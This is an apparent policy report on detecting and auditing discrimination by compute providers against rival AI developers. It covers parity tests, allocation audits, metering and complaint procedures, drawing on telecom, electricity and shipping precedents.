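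Suppose a provider's log for one quarter has 400 affiliate requests with a mean wait of 10 days and 100 rival requests with a mean wait of 12.5 days. If the standard deviation is 8 days in both groups, the standard error of the difference is 8 × √(1/400 + 1/100), or about 0.894 days. Dividing the 2.5-day gap by this standard error gives a z of about 2.8.

The usual threshold is 1.645, which a provider that treats both groups identically would exceed by chance 5% of the time. It would reach 2.8 only about three times in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation here. (New York's reports reversed the sign, so that a score below −1.645 meant worse service for rivals.)

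An ordinary z-test uses the variation in both groups' waits. A group of Bell Atlantic's rivals proposed leaving out the variation in the rivals' waits, because a company could otherwise make a gap harder to detect by serving its rivals erratically. If the rivals' waits in the example had a standard deviation of 24 days instead of 8, the ordinary statistic would fall to about 1.0, while the modified one would stay at 2.8. Bell Atlantic accepted the proposal, and the FCC found the test reasonable.

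But the modified version lets the provider hide a gap by making its own group's waits more erratic. Opdyke (2004) argued in *Misuse of the 'modified' t statistic in regulatory telecommunications* that key claims for the closely related modified t were false and that its use could undermine competition. A follow-up paper, *A Single, Powerful, Nonparametric Statistic for Continuous-data Telecommunications Parity Testing* (2005), describes the statistic as potentially open to manipulation. In the example, the affiliate could easily manipulate the result by filing four extra requests that it does not care about and letting each wait 100 days. Its mean wait would rise to 10.9 days and its standard deviation to 12, so the z would fall from 2.8 to 1.2 and the provider would pass.

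By 2006 New York had switched to permutation tests for its parity measures. In the example, the company would pool all 500 waits, draw 100 at random and calculate their average, then repeat this many times (Verizon's illustration uses 500,000). The company failed if no more than 5% of the random averages were longer than the rivals' actual average.

This method does not assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is useful because waits for compute are likely to be very uneven, with most small requests succeeding immediately and a few large ones taking months. The method still compares averages, so the affiliate's four useless requests would weaken it too.

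Another way to handle uneven waits is to compare their logarithms, so that an increase from 5 days to 10 counts the same as one from 100 to 200. California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, included an appendix on log transformations in its decision on telephone performance tests. Logarithms stop a few extreme waits from dominating the result, but those may be the waits that did the most harm. The overseer should therefore compare the share of requests in each group that took more than, say, 30 or 90 days, too. New York's measures similarly included the share of orders that Bell Atlantic completed within one day, two days and so on.

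### Why the test fails for the largest customers

With 10 rival requests instead of 100, the same 2.5-day gap gives a z of only about 1.0. A fair provider would show a gap at least that large against rivals by chance about one time in six, so the overseer could not tell whether the provider had discriminated. If the gap is real and lasting, the test has about a seven-in-eight chance of detecting it with 100 rival requests in a quarter, but only a one-in-four chance with 10.

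Combining quarters makes unequal treatment easier to detect. If the same pattern continued for a year, 40 rival requests and 1,600 affiliate requests would give a z of about 1.95, enough for the provider to fail the test. By then, however, a startup that needed accelerators in the first quarter may have run out of money.

Requests for giant clusters are too rare for this test to work. Suppose that in one year a provider receives five requests from affiliates and three from rivals for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators, and the affiliates' waits have a standard deviation of 60 days. By the same formula, rivals would have to wait an average of 72 days longer than affiliates to exceed the threshold, and the proper threshold for so few requests is even higher.

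A permutation test cannot detect unequal treatment when there are too few requests. With two requests from rivals and four from affiliates, there are only 15 ways to choose which two waits belong to the rivals. The rivals would have the two longest waits by chance one time in 15, or 6.7%, so the provider would pass a test at the 5% level however long the rivals waited.

Under New York's 2006 rules, the company calculated a score only if each group had at least 10 orders, or if one had slightly fewer and the other had more (six was enough if the other group had 30). Otherwise it published the averages and counts, with "SS" (small sample) in place of a score. An industry working group could then examine the result another way. The FCC had earlier asked for data on even the smallest samples, because a single order for a high-capacity line could be worth a lot of money.

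A parity test therefore works well for a provider's many small rentals but is nearly useless for the contracts that matter most to the leading AI developers. When the number of requests is very large, the test can also fail a provider over a trivial difference. In August 1999, Bell Atlantic completed more than 25,000 orders of one type for its own customers and several thousand comparable orders for rivals. With that many orders, a difference of six-hundredths of a day was enough to fail the test. An overseer should say in advance how large a gap must be to matter and how confident the overseer must be that the gap is real.

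### Comparing like with like

Suppose every customer who will accept any site waits 5 days, and every customer who insists on one site waits 20. If 80% of affiliates' requests are flexible about site but only 20% of rivals' are, affiliates wait 8 days on average and rivals wait 17. With a few hundred requests, the provider would fail the test badly even though it treated everyone equally.

The simplest correction is to compare requests that are similar in flexibility, size, site and type of accelerator. If this leaves too few requests in each group, a statistician can use regression to estimate how much each characteristic usually adds to the wait and whether affiliation makes any further difference. Waits should run from the start date the customer asked for, so a customer who asks in January for a cluster in June, and gets it on time, has a wait of zero.

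Bell Atlantic used such corrections in its defence. It submitted a study of sampled orders and argued that rivals often chose dates later than the first available and ordered more of the services that take longer to set up. FCC staff used the study to adjust the averages for one common type of order.

| Rivals' extra wait, in days | June 1999 | July 1999 | August 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.95 | 1.56 | 0.84 |
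| After both corrections | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The corrections explained most of the gap in June and July but only a fifth of it in August, and the remaining gap was statistically significant in all three months. The FCC still approved the application. It gave little weight to the waiting times because the data were flawed, and relied on other evidence, including missed appointments, indicating that Bell Atlantic served rivals at least as well as its own customers.

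The correction for later dates is the weaker of the two. If AT&T and MCI chose those dates because they could not get earlier ones, removing those orders from the comparison also removed some of the effects of poor service. The same could happen with compute. If rivals learn that a provider never gives them more than 2,000 accelerators at once, they will stop asking for 4,000, and a test that compares only requests of the same size will not detect the unequal treatment. The log's record of first enquiries might show that a rival originally wanted more.

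The overseer should adjust only for characteristics it chose in advance. A provider may propose adding "strategic importance", for example, but if it rates all its affiliates as strategic, adjusting for that would hide any favouritism towards them.

### False alarms and misleading averages

A provider that treats everyone equally will still fail about 5 of 100 independent tests at the 5% level. An overseer that punished every failure would punish honest providers every month. Wood and Sappington (2004), in *On the design of performance measurement plans*, found that the telephone plans could penalise a company even when it served its rivals as well as itself or better.

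One solution is to count the failures. A fair provider would fail 10 or more out of 100 independent tests only about 3% of the time, so 10 failures in a month deserve attention and 5 do not. Verizon used a similar rule for broad groups of measures, with a threshold based on the number of failures expected by chance. In practice the tests are not independent, because one late delivery can worsen several measures at once. Mallows's *Parity* (2002) lists such correlations among the technical problems of testing telephone companies, along with the difficulty of working in an adversarial setting rather than a scientific one.

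The requests may not be independent either. A developer's software might retry a failed on-demand request every minute, producing 1,440 refusals in a day. Together these are evidence of a single shortage, so the overseer should merge repeated attempts before running any test.

AT&T and Bell Atlantic disagreed about the threshold for failing the test. AT&T wanted one that a fair company would fail 15% of the time by chance, so that the risks of a false accusation and of missed discrimination would be closer to equal. In the example with 10 rival requests, this would raise the chance of detecting the 2.5-day gap from one in four to nearly one in two. Bell Atlantic defended the 5% level, and the FCC kept it, though the agency saw some appeal in balancing the two risks. For compute, a higher rate of false accusations makes sense if failing the test leads only to a closer look at the records,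 and a lower one if it leads directly to a payment.

A provider can also pass a test based on average waits while delaying rivals' largest requests. Suppose rivals make 95 requests for eight accelerators each, which the provider fills in 2 days, and five requests for 4,000 each, which it fills in 150 days. The average wait is 9.4 days, slightly better than the affiliates' 10 days. Weighted by the number of accelerators, it is about 145 days. Reporting results separately for each request size would reveal the delay.

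A provider could also serve most rivals well and mistreat only the one it fears most. New York's plan tested for this on the most important measures, but when rivals as a group had passed, an individual rival qualified for a credit only if its score was −4.935 or worse. In the running example, a rival with 10 requests would have to wait an average of nearly 13 days longer than the affiliates, which is more than twice their wait. This strict threshold avoids false alarms when there are dozens of rivals, but it also allows a lot of targeted mistreatment.

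Finally, an average of completed waits omits requests that the provider never fills. Bell Atlantic's average covered only completed orders, so the worst delays did not affect it until they ended. The 2006 plan also measured the share of certain orders that had been on hold for more than 30 days. An overseer of compute should count the wait so far on every open request and report refused and withdrawn requests separately, as electric utilities already do with refusals.

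### Comparing giant contracts one by one

For the few largest requests, the overseer can use matched comparison instead. It takes a rival's request, finds the most similar request from an affiliate, and asks the provider to explain each difference in how it handled them. The two requests should be for the same type of accelerator, in the same region, and of roughly the same size. They should also be made within a few months of each other, because a request made during a shortage is a poor comparison for one made when capacity is plentiful.

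The overseer should choose the pairs before it knows how long each customer waited. If the provider chooses them, it can match a badly treated rival with the one affiliate that also had to wait, while a rival given the choice will pick the affiliate that got the best deal.

The two requests at the start of this section don't match exactly, because the affiliate wanted four times as many accelerators for six times as long, but the overseer can still test the provider's explanation. Suppose the provider argues that it never breaks up a large block for a small order. If the log records that in January the provider took 1,000 accelerators out of a block of 8,000 for its own lab, it would have to explain why the rule applied to the rival and not to the lab. If the log instead records that the provider refused the lab's request for the same reason, its case would be much stronger.

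If no single affiliate request is similar enough to the rival's, the overseer can compare different terms of the rival's deal with different affiliate deals. It might compare the rival's price with the price in an affiliate's contract of the same length, and the rival's delivery date with the date for an affiliate's order of the same chips. This is less reliable, because a customer may have accepted a later date in exchange for a lower price.

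Pairs can add up to statistical evidence. If affiliates and rivals were equally likely to get the better treatment, affiliates would come out ahead in all of five pairs one time in 32, or about 3%. They would come out ahead in all of four pairs one time in 16, or about 6%, which is not significant at the 5% level. A provider with two or three suitable pairs a year would therefore take about two years to produce five, and a single exception among them would make the result not significant.

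A single pair doesn't give such a probability. How much it proves depends on the reason the provider gives for the difference and on whether anyone recorded that reason before the rival complained.

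## Auditing allocation decisions

When a provider receives only a few very large requests, an overseer has to examine its decisions one at a time. An allocation audit is an independent check of who asked for compute, who received it, when, and for what recorded reason. The auditor starts with the request log but has to check it against other records, because the provider wrote the log.

### Counting the accelerators

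The auditor first decides which sites, chips and months to examine, and which companies were affiliates on each date. The audit has to cover the provider's own teams. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that an AI company should not be able to avoid AI safety rules by classifying its use of compute as internal. The auditor should also look at the weeks just before the chosen period, in case the provider moved accelerators to its AI lab in time to keep them out of the audit.

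The auditor must next find out how many accelerators exist. Suppose the provider reports 100,000 installed in the invented region from earlier sections, but purchase records show that manufacturers delivered 108,000. The auditor finds 3,000 in a warehouse and shipping papers for 2,000 that went to another region. The racks should therefore hold 103,000, which is 3,000 more than the provider reported. The provider may have scrapped the missing accelerators, or they may be running the AI lab's jobs in a building that the provider calls private. Checking serial numbers in a random selection of racks would help to determine which.

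The auditor then checks that the provider's reported uses add up to the total accelerator-hours available, which is 72 million for 100,000 accelerators over 30 days.

| Reported use | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Out of service | 4,000 | 2.88 million |
| Committed | 80,000 | 57.60 million |
| Operating reserve | 12,000 | 8.64 million |
| Available | 4,000 | 2.88 million |
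| **Total** | **100,000** | **72.00 million** |

Outside customers can confirm their share of the committed hours from their own invoices. Nobody outside the company can confirm the affiliate's share or the reserve, so the auditor needs usage records for individual machines.

Electricity use provides a rough cross-check, because a working accelerator draws much more power than an idle one. This example assumes that each accelerator uses 1.4 kilowatts when working, including its share of cooling, 0.4 when idle and nothing when broken. If every committed accelerator is working and the other 16,000 are idle, the region should draw 118.4 megawatts. A meter reading of 125.4 megawatts would be 7 megawatts too high, which is the extra power that 7,000 supposedly idle accelerators would use if they were working. But the committed machines account for 112 megawatts of the expected total, so if they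 draw just 5% more than the auditor assumed, that explains 5.6 of the extra 7 megawatts. The reading therefore justifies asking for usage records, but is too weak as evidence to support an accusation.

A compute provider can report its total capacity correctly but misclassify parts of it. FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) describes a similar problem at a municipal utility, which for several years reported forced outages at a generator as reserve shutdowns, so that a broken plant appeared to be on standby. The utility blamed poor training, admitted the error promptly and calculated the excess revenue it had received, which went to the market participants who had lost money. A compute provider could make the same mistake, or mislabel machines deliberately and claim it was a mistake. Labelling broken accelerators as reserve overstates the reserve, while labelling working ones as broken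 understates the capacity available to rent. Checking repair records for a sample of machines would expose both.

### Choosing which requests to examine

No auditor can reconstruct every decision. Suppose a provider refused 400 requests in a year, and 20 of the refusals were unjustified. A random sample of 40 refusals has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. If only two refusals were unjustified, the chance falls to 19%. A provider that wants to hold back one dangerous rival may need to refuse only one or two requests, so the auditor should examine every request for more than perhaps 1,000 accelerators and sample the rest.

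The sample should include requests that the provider granted, especially to affiliates, because the auditor often can't understand a refusal without seeing the decision that used up the capacity. The auditor should check that each delivery recorded in the log took place, and should also pick accelerators that changed hands and look for the request behind each change. The second check finds transfers missing from the log, such as when a lab took over 2,000 accelerators without a written request.

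The sample should include quotes too, since a provider can turn a customer away by quoting too high a price. The World Shipping Council, whose members run about 90% of the world's scheduled liner services, conceded in court that quoting a billion dollars is no different in practice from refusing to deal (Ginsburg, 2026, *World Shipping Council v. Federal Maritime Commission and United States of America*). The council was challenging a US rule on refusals of space aboard ships. An auditor who looked only at requests marked "refused" would miss customers who gave up after receiving an absurd quote.

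### Rebuilding a decision

For each request in the sample, the auditor reconstructs what the provider knew on the day of the decision. This requires the inventory as it stood then, the policy in force, the drafts of the offer and the messages between the people involved.

Take the rival that asked for 4,000 linked accelerators on 1 March and lost out to an affiliate's order for 16,000. The log records that a manager put the whole block on hold on 27 February, before either request was complete. But the rival had first enquired on 12 February. The auditor would want to know whether the salesperson who took that enquiry told the manager about it before the hold, and whether anyone from the affiliate did too.

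Much of the evidence about allocation decisions will be in emails and chat messages, if they still exist. FERC warns that emails about business decisions can count as records that a company must keep, so a general policy of deleting old emails can break the rules. Its auditors have found such violations in recent audits. A compute rule should explicitly cover chat messages and require providers to keep them as long as they keep the log.

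The auditor then interviews everyone who could have changed the result. The auditor can identify them from the list of software accounts with permission to place a hold, move a customer in the queue or release spares. This list is a better guide than an organisation chart because a junior engineer may have that permission and a vice-president may not. The auditor should interview each person separately and ask them to describe the decision before showing them any documents.

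Suppose the manager explains that the affiliate's training plan already called for 16,000 accelerators from 20 March. If the plan dates from January, the explanation fits the timeline, although the provider still has to say why the affiliate's needs never went through the log. If the plan dates only from 5 March, the manager cannot have relied on it in February.

Software makes many of the smaller decisions, and an auditor can test software more directly than a manager's judgment. If the provider has kept the version and settings it used, the auditor can rerun an old request with only the customer's identity changed. A different answer would be very strong evidence of discrimination. A provider may also use an AI model to allocate capacity, and electricity regulators have begun to address a similar use of AI in energy trading. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance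 Guidance* (2026), a law firm's account of guidance that FERC issued on 19 November, a company remains responsible for manipulative trades directed by its AI. FERC also recommends that traders keep the prompts and instructions they used to train their models, and existing rules on retaining trade data may already cover these records. An auditor of compute would need the same records, since a model told to "protect strategic workloads" might favour the provider's affiliates even if its instructions never named a rival.

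### Testing the reserve

The auditor tests the stated reserve by comparing it with the number of spares the provider has needed. If the provider never used more than 3,800 spares at once in the past year, a reserve of 5,000 leaves a comfortable margin, while one of 12,000 is more than three times that peak. The auditor has to exclude any spares the AI lab borrowed for its own work, because counting them would make an oversized reserve look necessary.

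If a new type of chip has too short a failure history, the provider could start with a generous reserve based on the manufacturer's failure rates and reduce it after six months of use. The auditor should also test each training network separately.

### Telling a sound reason from a pretext

A provider's business reason for an allocation decision is more believable if it was true at the time, if the provider wrote it down before any dispute began, and if the provider applied the same reason to its affiliates.

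| Provider's explanation | Supporting evidence | Evidence of a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| No linked block was free | Usage records from that day show every block occupied | The provider cleared a block for an affiliate a few days later |
| It needed the spares | Failures on that network had recently used most of them | The affiliate was running jobs on them |
| The order would break up a large block | The provider had refused its own lab for the same reason | It had split the block for the lab |
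| The customer might not pay | A credit check from before the decision, to a standard that affiliates also had to meet | No check, or an affiliate with weaker finances passed |
| The site was not ready | Dated records of construction and testing | The affiliate was already working there |

The right-hand column lists mostly the provider's actions rather than its paperwork, because paperwork is easy to produce. A company called Malmo raised this problem when the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates US ocean shipping, was writing its rule on refusals of vessel space. According to the commission's *Definition of Unreasonable Refusal to Deal or Negotiate* (2024), Malmo argued that a carrier planning to cut off a customer could first send internal emails giving legitimate-sounding reasons. Malmo wanted the commission to give such documents less weight than the customer's evidence. The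 commission refused because a carrier must be able to defend itself, and presuming that its documents are pretexts would be unfair. It promised to weigh all the evidence case by case.

The commission was right to reject a general presumption, since most internal emails are probably honest. But an auditor can give more weight to records that nobody created to explain a refusal, such as repair tickets, usage logs and minutes of meetings on other subjects.

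A simple technical measure would also stop a provider from secretly rewriting the log later. Each night the provider would send the overseer a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's entries, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The overseer would learn nothing about customers from the code. If the provider later changed the reason it gave on 27 February, the log would no longer match the code sent that night. The measure would not detect a reason that was already false when entered.

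Some motives will remain unclear even after a thorough investigation. FERC's staff investigated whether a company had placed a large volume of trades to push down electricity prices and so benefit a related financial position. They took sworn testimony, reviewed documents and analysed data extensively, then closed the case because a violation would be difficult to prove. In another case, they found that a generator's suspicious behaviour was profitable in itself, consistent with the market's rules and not deceptive, and closed that case too.

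A compute provider could often make the second defence, since favouring its own product can be profitable without any wish to harm a rival. An audit can establish that this was the real reason, but not whether it is acceptable. The law has to settle that, ideally by listing permitted reasons in advance. The auditor would then check whether a listed reason applied, which is much easier than working out what a manager was thinking.

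### What metering can prove

Researchers have studied how to measure compute use, mostly so that governments can detect dangerous AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to working.

Providers already collect the most useful data for an allocation audit. For billing and maintenance, they record the type and number of accelerators each customer uses, for how long, how the accelerators are networked, and how much power and bandwidth they consume. Heim and colleagues find that providers can probably use such data to calculate how much compute a job consumed, and to tell whether it was training a large model, without reading the customer's code. An auditor could use the same data to establish that an affiliate had 16,000 accelerators from 20 March, and that they shared a fast network and were in use.

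In these proposals the provider helps the government check on its customers, but in an allocation audit the provider itself is under suspicion, and it controls the records. Ansari notes that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Such software could reveal that supposedly spare accelerators were training the lab's next model. But nobody has systematically tested it against someone trying to disguise the work, and a provider would be well placed to disguise it.

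Power readings are harder to fake, especially if they come from the electricity supplier. Ansari rates them usable now for coarse detection, but finds no published study of how often they wrongly indicate AI training.

A meter inside each chip would provide better evidence than billing records and inspections. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them weak evidence if the owner is dishonest. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An overseer starting work in 2027 would therefore rely on billing records and inspections into the 2030s.

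Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, since making it impossible is unrealistic. A large listed company would find it hard to hide 10,000 accelerators for long, because it has thousands of employees, its customers keep their own invoices, and an outside supplier bills it for power.

Metering can show that a provider had capacity and who used it, which is enough to disprove a false claim that none existed. But even better meters could not answer the central question of why the provider allocated it that way. If two providers each gave 16,000 accelerators to an affiliate and none to a rival, their chips would produce identical readings, even if one refused because the rival had failed a credit check and the other because an executive wanted to delay the rival's next model. Auditors have to establish the motive from messages, interviews and the treatment of similar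 requests.

### Audits by a regulator's own staff

According to FERC's 2025 report, its own auditors choose companies and subjects by risk, using public information and advice from colleagues, and usually do not suspect the company of wrongdoing. Every audit also reviews the company's internal compliance programme. FERC publishes each finished audit report, including the methods, findings and recommendations, so that other companies can correct the same faults.

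In fiscal year 2025, FERC completed 10 audits of electricity, gas and oil companies, with 63 findings of noncompliance and 260 recommendations. No company contested any of them. The auditors directed $9.4 million in refunds and estimated that they had kept another $70.2 million of improper costs out of future bills. Most of this concerned accounting problems, such as lobbying and merger costs that utilities had passed on to customers, so the totals don't measure how well FERC polices access to the grid.

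The findings about access are more instructive. Four recent audits found incomplete or inaccurate figures for spare transmission capacity on OASIS, more than a decade after FERC overhauled the rules for calculating them. Others found utilities that had not posted discounts, their reasons for cutting service or the required data on how long studies took. One gas pipeline misapplied its own rules for allocating capacity. An oil pipeline company had written rules for prorationing, which means sharing out space when customers ask for more than the pipe can carry, but still made mistakes in doing it. Prorationing is the closest parallel in the report to dividing scarce accelerators among customers.

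FERC tracks each recommendation until the company has carried it out. It reports that 97% of recommendations met its six-month target in 2025, but that figure includes especially complex recommendations on which the company had only taken "active and continuous steps". For a compute audit, the follow-up should include a fresh sample of requests, because a provider can adopt a new allocation policy within six months and still allocate compute as it did before.

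The main weakness is that audits are infrequent. FERC expected about 140 organisations to be subject to the OASIS rules in 1996. Even if all ten of a year's audits had gone to those organisations rather than to gas or oil companies, each would have been audited about once every 14 years. A compute overseer would have far fewer companies to cover, and could audit the three largest providers every year.

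FERC also gets help from market monitors, specialists who continuously watch trading in the regional electricity markets. They must refer a case to FERC whenever they have reason to believe that anyone, including the grid operator, has broken the rules. They made 22 referrals in 2025, and 16 became investigations.

One earlier referral involved the kind of conduct that a compute-access obligation is meant to prevent. Stronghold Digital Mining and a related company owned a power plant and were obliged to offer its full available capacity to the regional market, but they held some back to run their own cryptocurrency mining. Stronghold admitted the violation and agreed to pay about $1.4 million in penalties and returned profits. A monitor of this kind would suit compute, because a hidden loan of spare accelerators may last only a week and leave little trace by the time an annual audit begins.

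### A watchdog inside the company

BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, owned the local lines that its broadband competitors rented. In 2005 it promised the regulator, Ofcom, that it would run them through a separate division, Openreach, and serve competitors on the same terms as its own retail business. Compliance was monitored first within BT, by an Equality of Access Board with a majority of independent members, which reported every year. Ofcom kept the power to enforce the promises.

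An internal board can see problems early and ask for documents without a legal fight, but it relies on the company for its information and staff. BT's internal board was in place throughout 2013 and 2014, when BT engaged in the conduct for which Ofcom later fined it. By then Ofcom was also worried about BT's influence over Openreach's strategy and investment. The board checked specific promises, so it was poorly placed to police that influence. In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, and Ofcom set up its own monitoring unit.

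Oversight of compute access could have the same gap. A board might confirm that the provider handled every request fairly while the company planned its next three data centres around its affiliate's needs.

### Filing a policy with the regulator

The Federal Maritime Commission's 2024 rule requires much less of companies than an audit does. In 2022, Congress told the commission to define when an ocean carrier unreasonably refuses to deal or negotiate over vessel space, partly because American exporters were struggling to get their goods aboard ships. The rule covers containers on carriers that operate their own vessels.

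The eCFR's current *Definition of unreasonable refusal of cargo space accommodations when available* defines conduct as unreasonable if it "unduly restricts" shippers' ability to meaningfully access a carrier's services. Each carrier must file a documented export policy once a year, covering its pricing strategies, services, equipment provision and markets served. Where relevant, the policy should also explain what help the carrier will offer a shipper it turns away.

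When the commission judges a refusal, it may consider whether the carrier followed its policy, negotiated in good faith and had legitimate "transportation factors", such as the ship's stability or bad weather. Other operational reasons count only if they were outside the carrier's control and not reasonably foreseeable. A compute rule could borrow this test. A failed cooling system would count, but a shortage caused by the provider promising the same accelerators twice would not.

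The policy gives investigators something to compare with the carrier's conduct, but the rule has several weak points:

- The carrier has to file a policy and does not have to follow it. The commission changed the wording to make this clear after a commenter argued that a departure is not necessarily unreasonable.
- The policy is confidential, so a rejected shipper usually cannot tell whether the carrier departed from it. The commission can disclose it in a legal proceeding, but by then the shipper has already had to decide whether to bring a case.
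- A carrier may file an updated policy whenever it likes. A compute rule should apply each new version only to requests made after the filing.
- The rule does not require a record of individual requests. The commission would learn how a carrier intends to treat exporters in general, and little about how it treated any one of them.

Ginsburg, writing for a federal appeals court in March 2026, held that the commission can demand a carrier's current plans, such as pricing strategies, because they are facts about its business, which the law allows the commission to collect. The World Shipping Council had argued that the commission could demand only records of past events. The court also let the commission treat an extreme price as evidence of a refusal, even though the commission has no power to set rates, provided that it considers the carrier's explanation.

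The council also objected that the commission had dropped "business decisions" from the list of factors. According to *Court Upholds Carrier Limits in Refusing to Deal with Shippers* (2026), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the court answered that the commission may still consider them. A carrier can therefore still defend a refusal as a business decision. The ruling establishes that the filing requirement is lawful, but it does not show whether exporters now find it easier to get space.

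### Self-certification

The cheapest method is to have the company certify its own compliance. The commission considered this for shipping, but its revised proposal in the Federal Register (2023) removed the voluntary certification and made the export policy mandatory instead.

A US export rule of January 2026 also reportedly requires sellers of certain AI chips to certify that exports will not delay American orders, and the GAIN AI Act relies on a similar certificate. Both measures concern the sale of chips, not the rental of compute.

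A seller can keep a promise not to delay orders and still favor foreign customers. Suppose it quotes an American customer nine months for delivery and meets that date, while a foreign customer who ordered later gets the same chips in three months. To check the certificate, an official would need the seller's order book, with the date of each order, the delivery date first requested, the date offered and the date of shipment. The certificate would add little to those records.

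A compute provider's compliance certificate may change behaviour if a named executive signs it and faces a penalty for a false statement. The executive will probably ask for evidence before signing, so the company ends up doing some of its own auditing. The certificate should therefore make a testable claim, such as that every transfer of more than 100 accelerators to an affiliate has an entry in the log, rather than a vague one such as "We treat all customers fairly".

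### Paying the auditor and protecting customers' data

If the overseer lacks enough staff, it will have to hire outside firms. The provider should pay for the audit, since being audited is a condition of being allowed to compete with its own customers. But it should not choose the firm, because an auditor whose next contract depends on the provider has a reason to accept weak explanations. The overseer can appoint the auditor, set the fee and collect the money from providers through a levy.

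Conflicts of interest will be common, because the firms with enough staff for this work often sell consulting services built on the same clouds. The overseer should bar an auditor from other work for the provider during the audit and for a few years afterwards, and change firms periodically. It also has to give the auditor direct, read-only access to the provider's systems. Otherwise the auditor would depend on data the provider prepares, as the coordinator at Entergy did.

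An auditor with that access will see sensitive information about customers but does not need the most valuable of it. Heim and colleagues distinguish between how much compute a job used, which providers can calculate from data they already hold, and details such as what data trained the model, which require access to the customer's code or data. An allocation audit needs only the amount of compute used. The auditor has no reason to see training data, model weights or users' conversations, and the law should state this.

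Contracts and sales messages are harder to handle because they can reveal that a developer plans a very large training run in the spring, or is running out of money, yet the auditor often needs them to judge a refusal. Providers should not be able to withhold them by citing a confidentiality clause, so the law would have to override such clauses for the audit and impose the same duty of secrecy on the auditor.

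Removing customers' names from the published report gives limited protection when only three or four developers in the world could have placed an order for 50,000 accelerators. The overseer could publish totals and the rules the provider broke, delay the details of the largest deals until the clusters are running, and tell each customer privately how the provider handled that customer's request. The provider's cloud managers will need the full findings to correct their mistakes. Its AI lab should receive only the public version, because it would otherwise learn from the audit what its rivals are planning.

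## Handling complaints and disputes

An auditor might discover an unfair refusal a year after it happened, which is too late for a developer that needs a cluster in two months. Complaints can be faster because the developer already knows that the provider turned it away. But the developer rarely knows why, and the provider holds nearly all the records that could explain the refusal.

### A refusal 60 days before a training run

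Suppose a rival lab wants 8,000 linked accelerators in the invented region for four months, starting in 60 days. It checks the provider's booking system, which shows that such an order would fit. The next morning it files a complete request. That afternoon (day 0), a salesperson replies that no linked block is free.

The lab has a numbered receipt for its request, the refusal code and a dated copy of the system's answer. With these it can prove that the salesperson contradicted the system. It can't prove discrimination, because another customer might have booked the block overnight, or a cooling system might have failed. To rule these out, it needs four things from the provider:

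- a record of who held each linked block on day 0, and since when;
- the location of the operating reserve, with the failure records that justify it;
- any manual holds, and the names of the people who placed them;
- the use of the block in the following weeks, and the provider's handling of similar requests from affiliates.

The lab's own staff should not read all of these records, since they would learn when a competitor plans to train its next model. Courts often show such records only to outside lawyers and experts, who promise not to pass them on.

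If the provider needs two weeks to clear, test and hand over a cluster, an order issued after day 46 comes too late to meet the start date. FERC put the average effort of writing a complaint in 2026 at 160 hours and $16,480, though it called this a rough estimate because complainants range from individuals to huge companies. Two people working full time would need two weeks, so the lab files on day 14.

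FERC's procedure would leave very little time for a decision. According to the eCFR's *Complaints (Rule 206)*, the accused company normally has 20 days to answer, or 30 if the complainant asks to keep some information confidential. The lab would probably ask for this, because its complaint gives the size and date of its next training run. The answer would then be due on day 44, two days before the last day a ruling would be useful. Without confidentiality, it would be due on day 34.

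Some disputes last far longer. In May 2015, three complaints challenged the result of an electricity capacity auction in one zone of the Midwestern grid. A federal court sent FERC's rulings on them back for reconsideration in 2021, and FERC approved a settlement only in August 2025. Dynegy, a company that had sold in the auction, agreed to pay $38 million. Ten years is exceptional. Money could still make up for a high price after that long, but it could not restore the lab's place in a race to release a model.

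### Existing routes for complaints

Regulators already run several procedures that a legislature could copy. The table compares six of them.

| Route | Who may complain | Time limit | Access to evidence | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC hotline | Anyone, anonymously if they prefer | None | Staff make enquiries; the caller has no right to documents | No |
| FERC formal complaint | Any person | 20 or 30 days for the answer, none for the decision | Mostly the complainant's own, unless there is a hearing | Yes |
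| FCC complaint under section 208 | Any person | Five months, if the dispute is over the lawfulness of a charge or practice | Up to 10 written questions, filed with the complaint | Yes |
| US shipping charge complaint | Any person | The commission must act "promptly" | The commission investigates | Yes, it can order a refund |
| EU Data Act, Article 10 | Cloud customers and providers, in disputes over switching | 90 days | Each side sees the other's submissions | Only if both sides agreed to that beforehand |
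| UK final offers | Nobody directly; the competition authority starts the process | Normally six months | The authority can demand information | Yes, on the regulated company |

If the lab filed on day 14, it would get a ruling by day 104 under a 90-day limit, by about day 166 under a five-month limit and by about day 197 under a six-month limit. All three dates fall after the training run should have begun.

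**FERC's hotline** is the easiest to use. Staff look into allegations such as abuse of an affiliate relationship, and some calls lead to investigations. In fiscal year 2025 the hotline received 304 calls and enquiries, and FERC resolved 297 of them within the year. "Resolved" includes cases where staff gave advice, the caller stopped replying, or staff could not discuss the matter because it was already before the commission. Many calls concern subjects outside FERC's powers. The GRC Report's *U.S. Energy Regulator Sharpens Focus on Market Integrity & Oversight in 2025* counts 24 new investigations that year from all sources. Even if each had begun with a different call, fewer than one call in 12 would have led to an investigation.

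Anyone filing a **formal complaint** with FERC must explain which rule the company broke and how, estimate the financial harm in good faith, attach every supporting document they can obtain, and state what they want FERC to order. FERC can then send willing parties to mediation, appoint a judge to help them settle, decide on the written submissions, or hold a hearing. In 1999, FERC shortened the time for answering a complaint to 20 days and added a Fast Track for highly time-sensitive cases. On the Fast Track, it may shorten the answer deadline further and speed up decisions on temporary relief, but the eCFR text sets no date for a final ruling.

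FERC receives about 50 to 70 formal complaints a year across electricity, gas, oil pipelines and hydropower. It estimates that processing them takes the equivalent of four full-time employees and costs $852,000 a year, or roughly $14,000 per complaint. For disputes worth less than $100,000 with little effect on anyone else, it has a simpler form and a 10-day deadline for answers. A startup whose provider refused to rent it 64 accelerators for a month could use a similar process. At $3 an hour per accelerator, that order is worth about $138,000, so a compute rule would need a somewhat higher limit.

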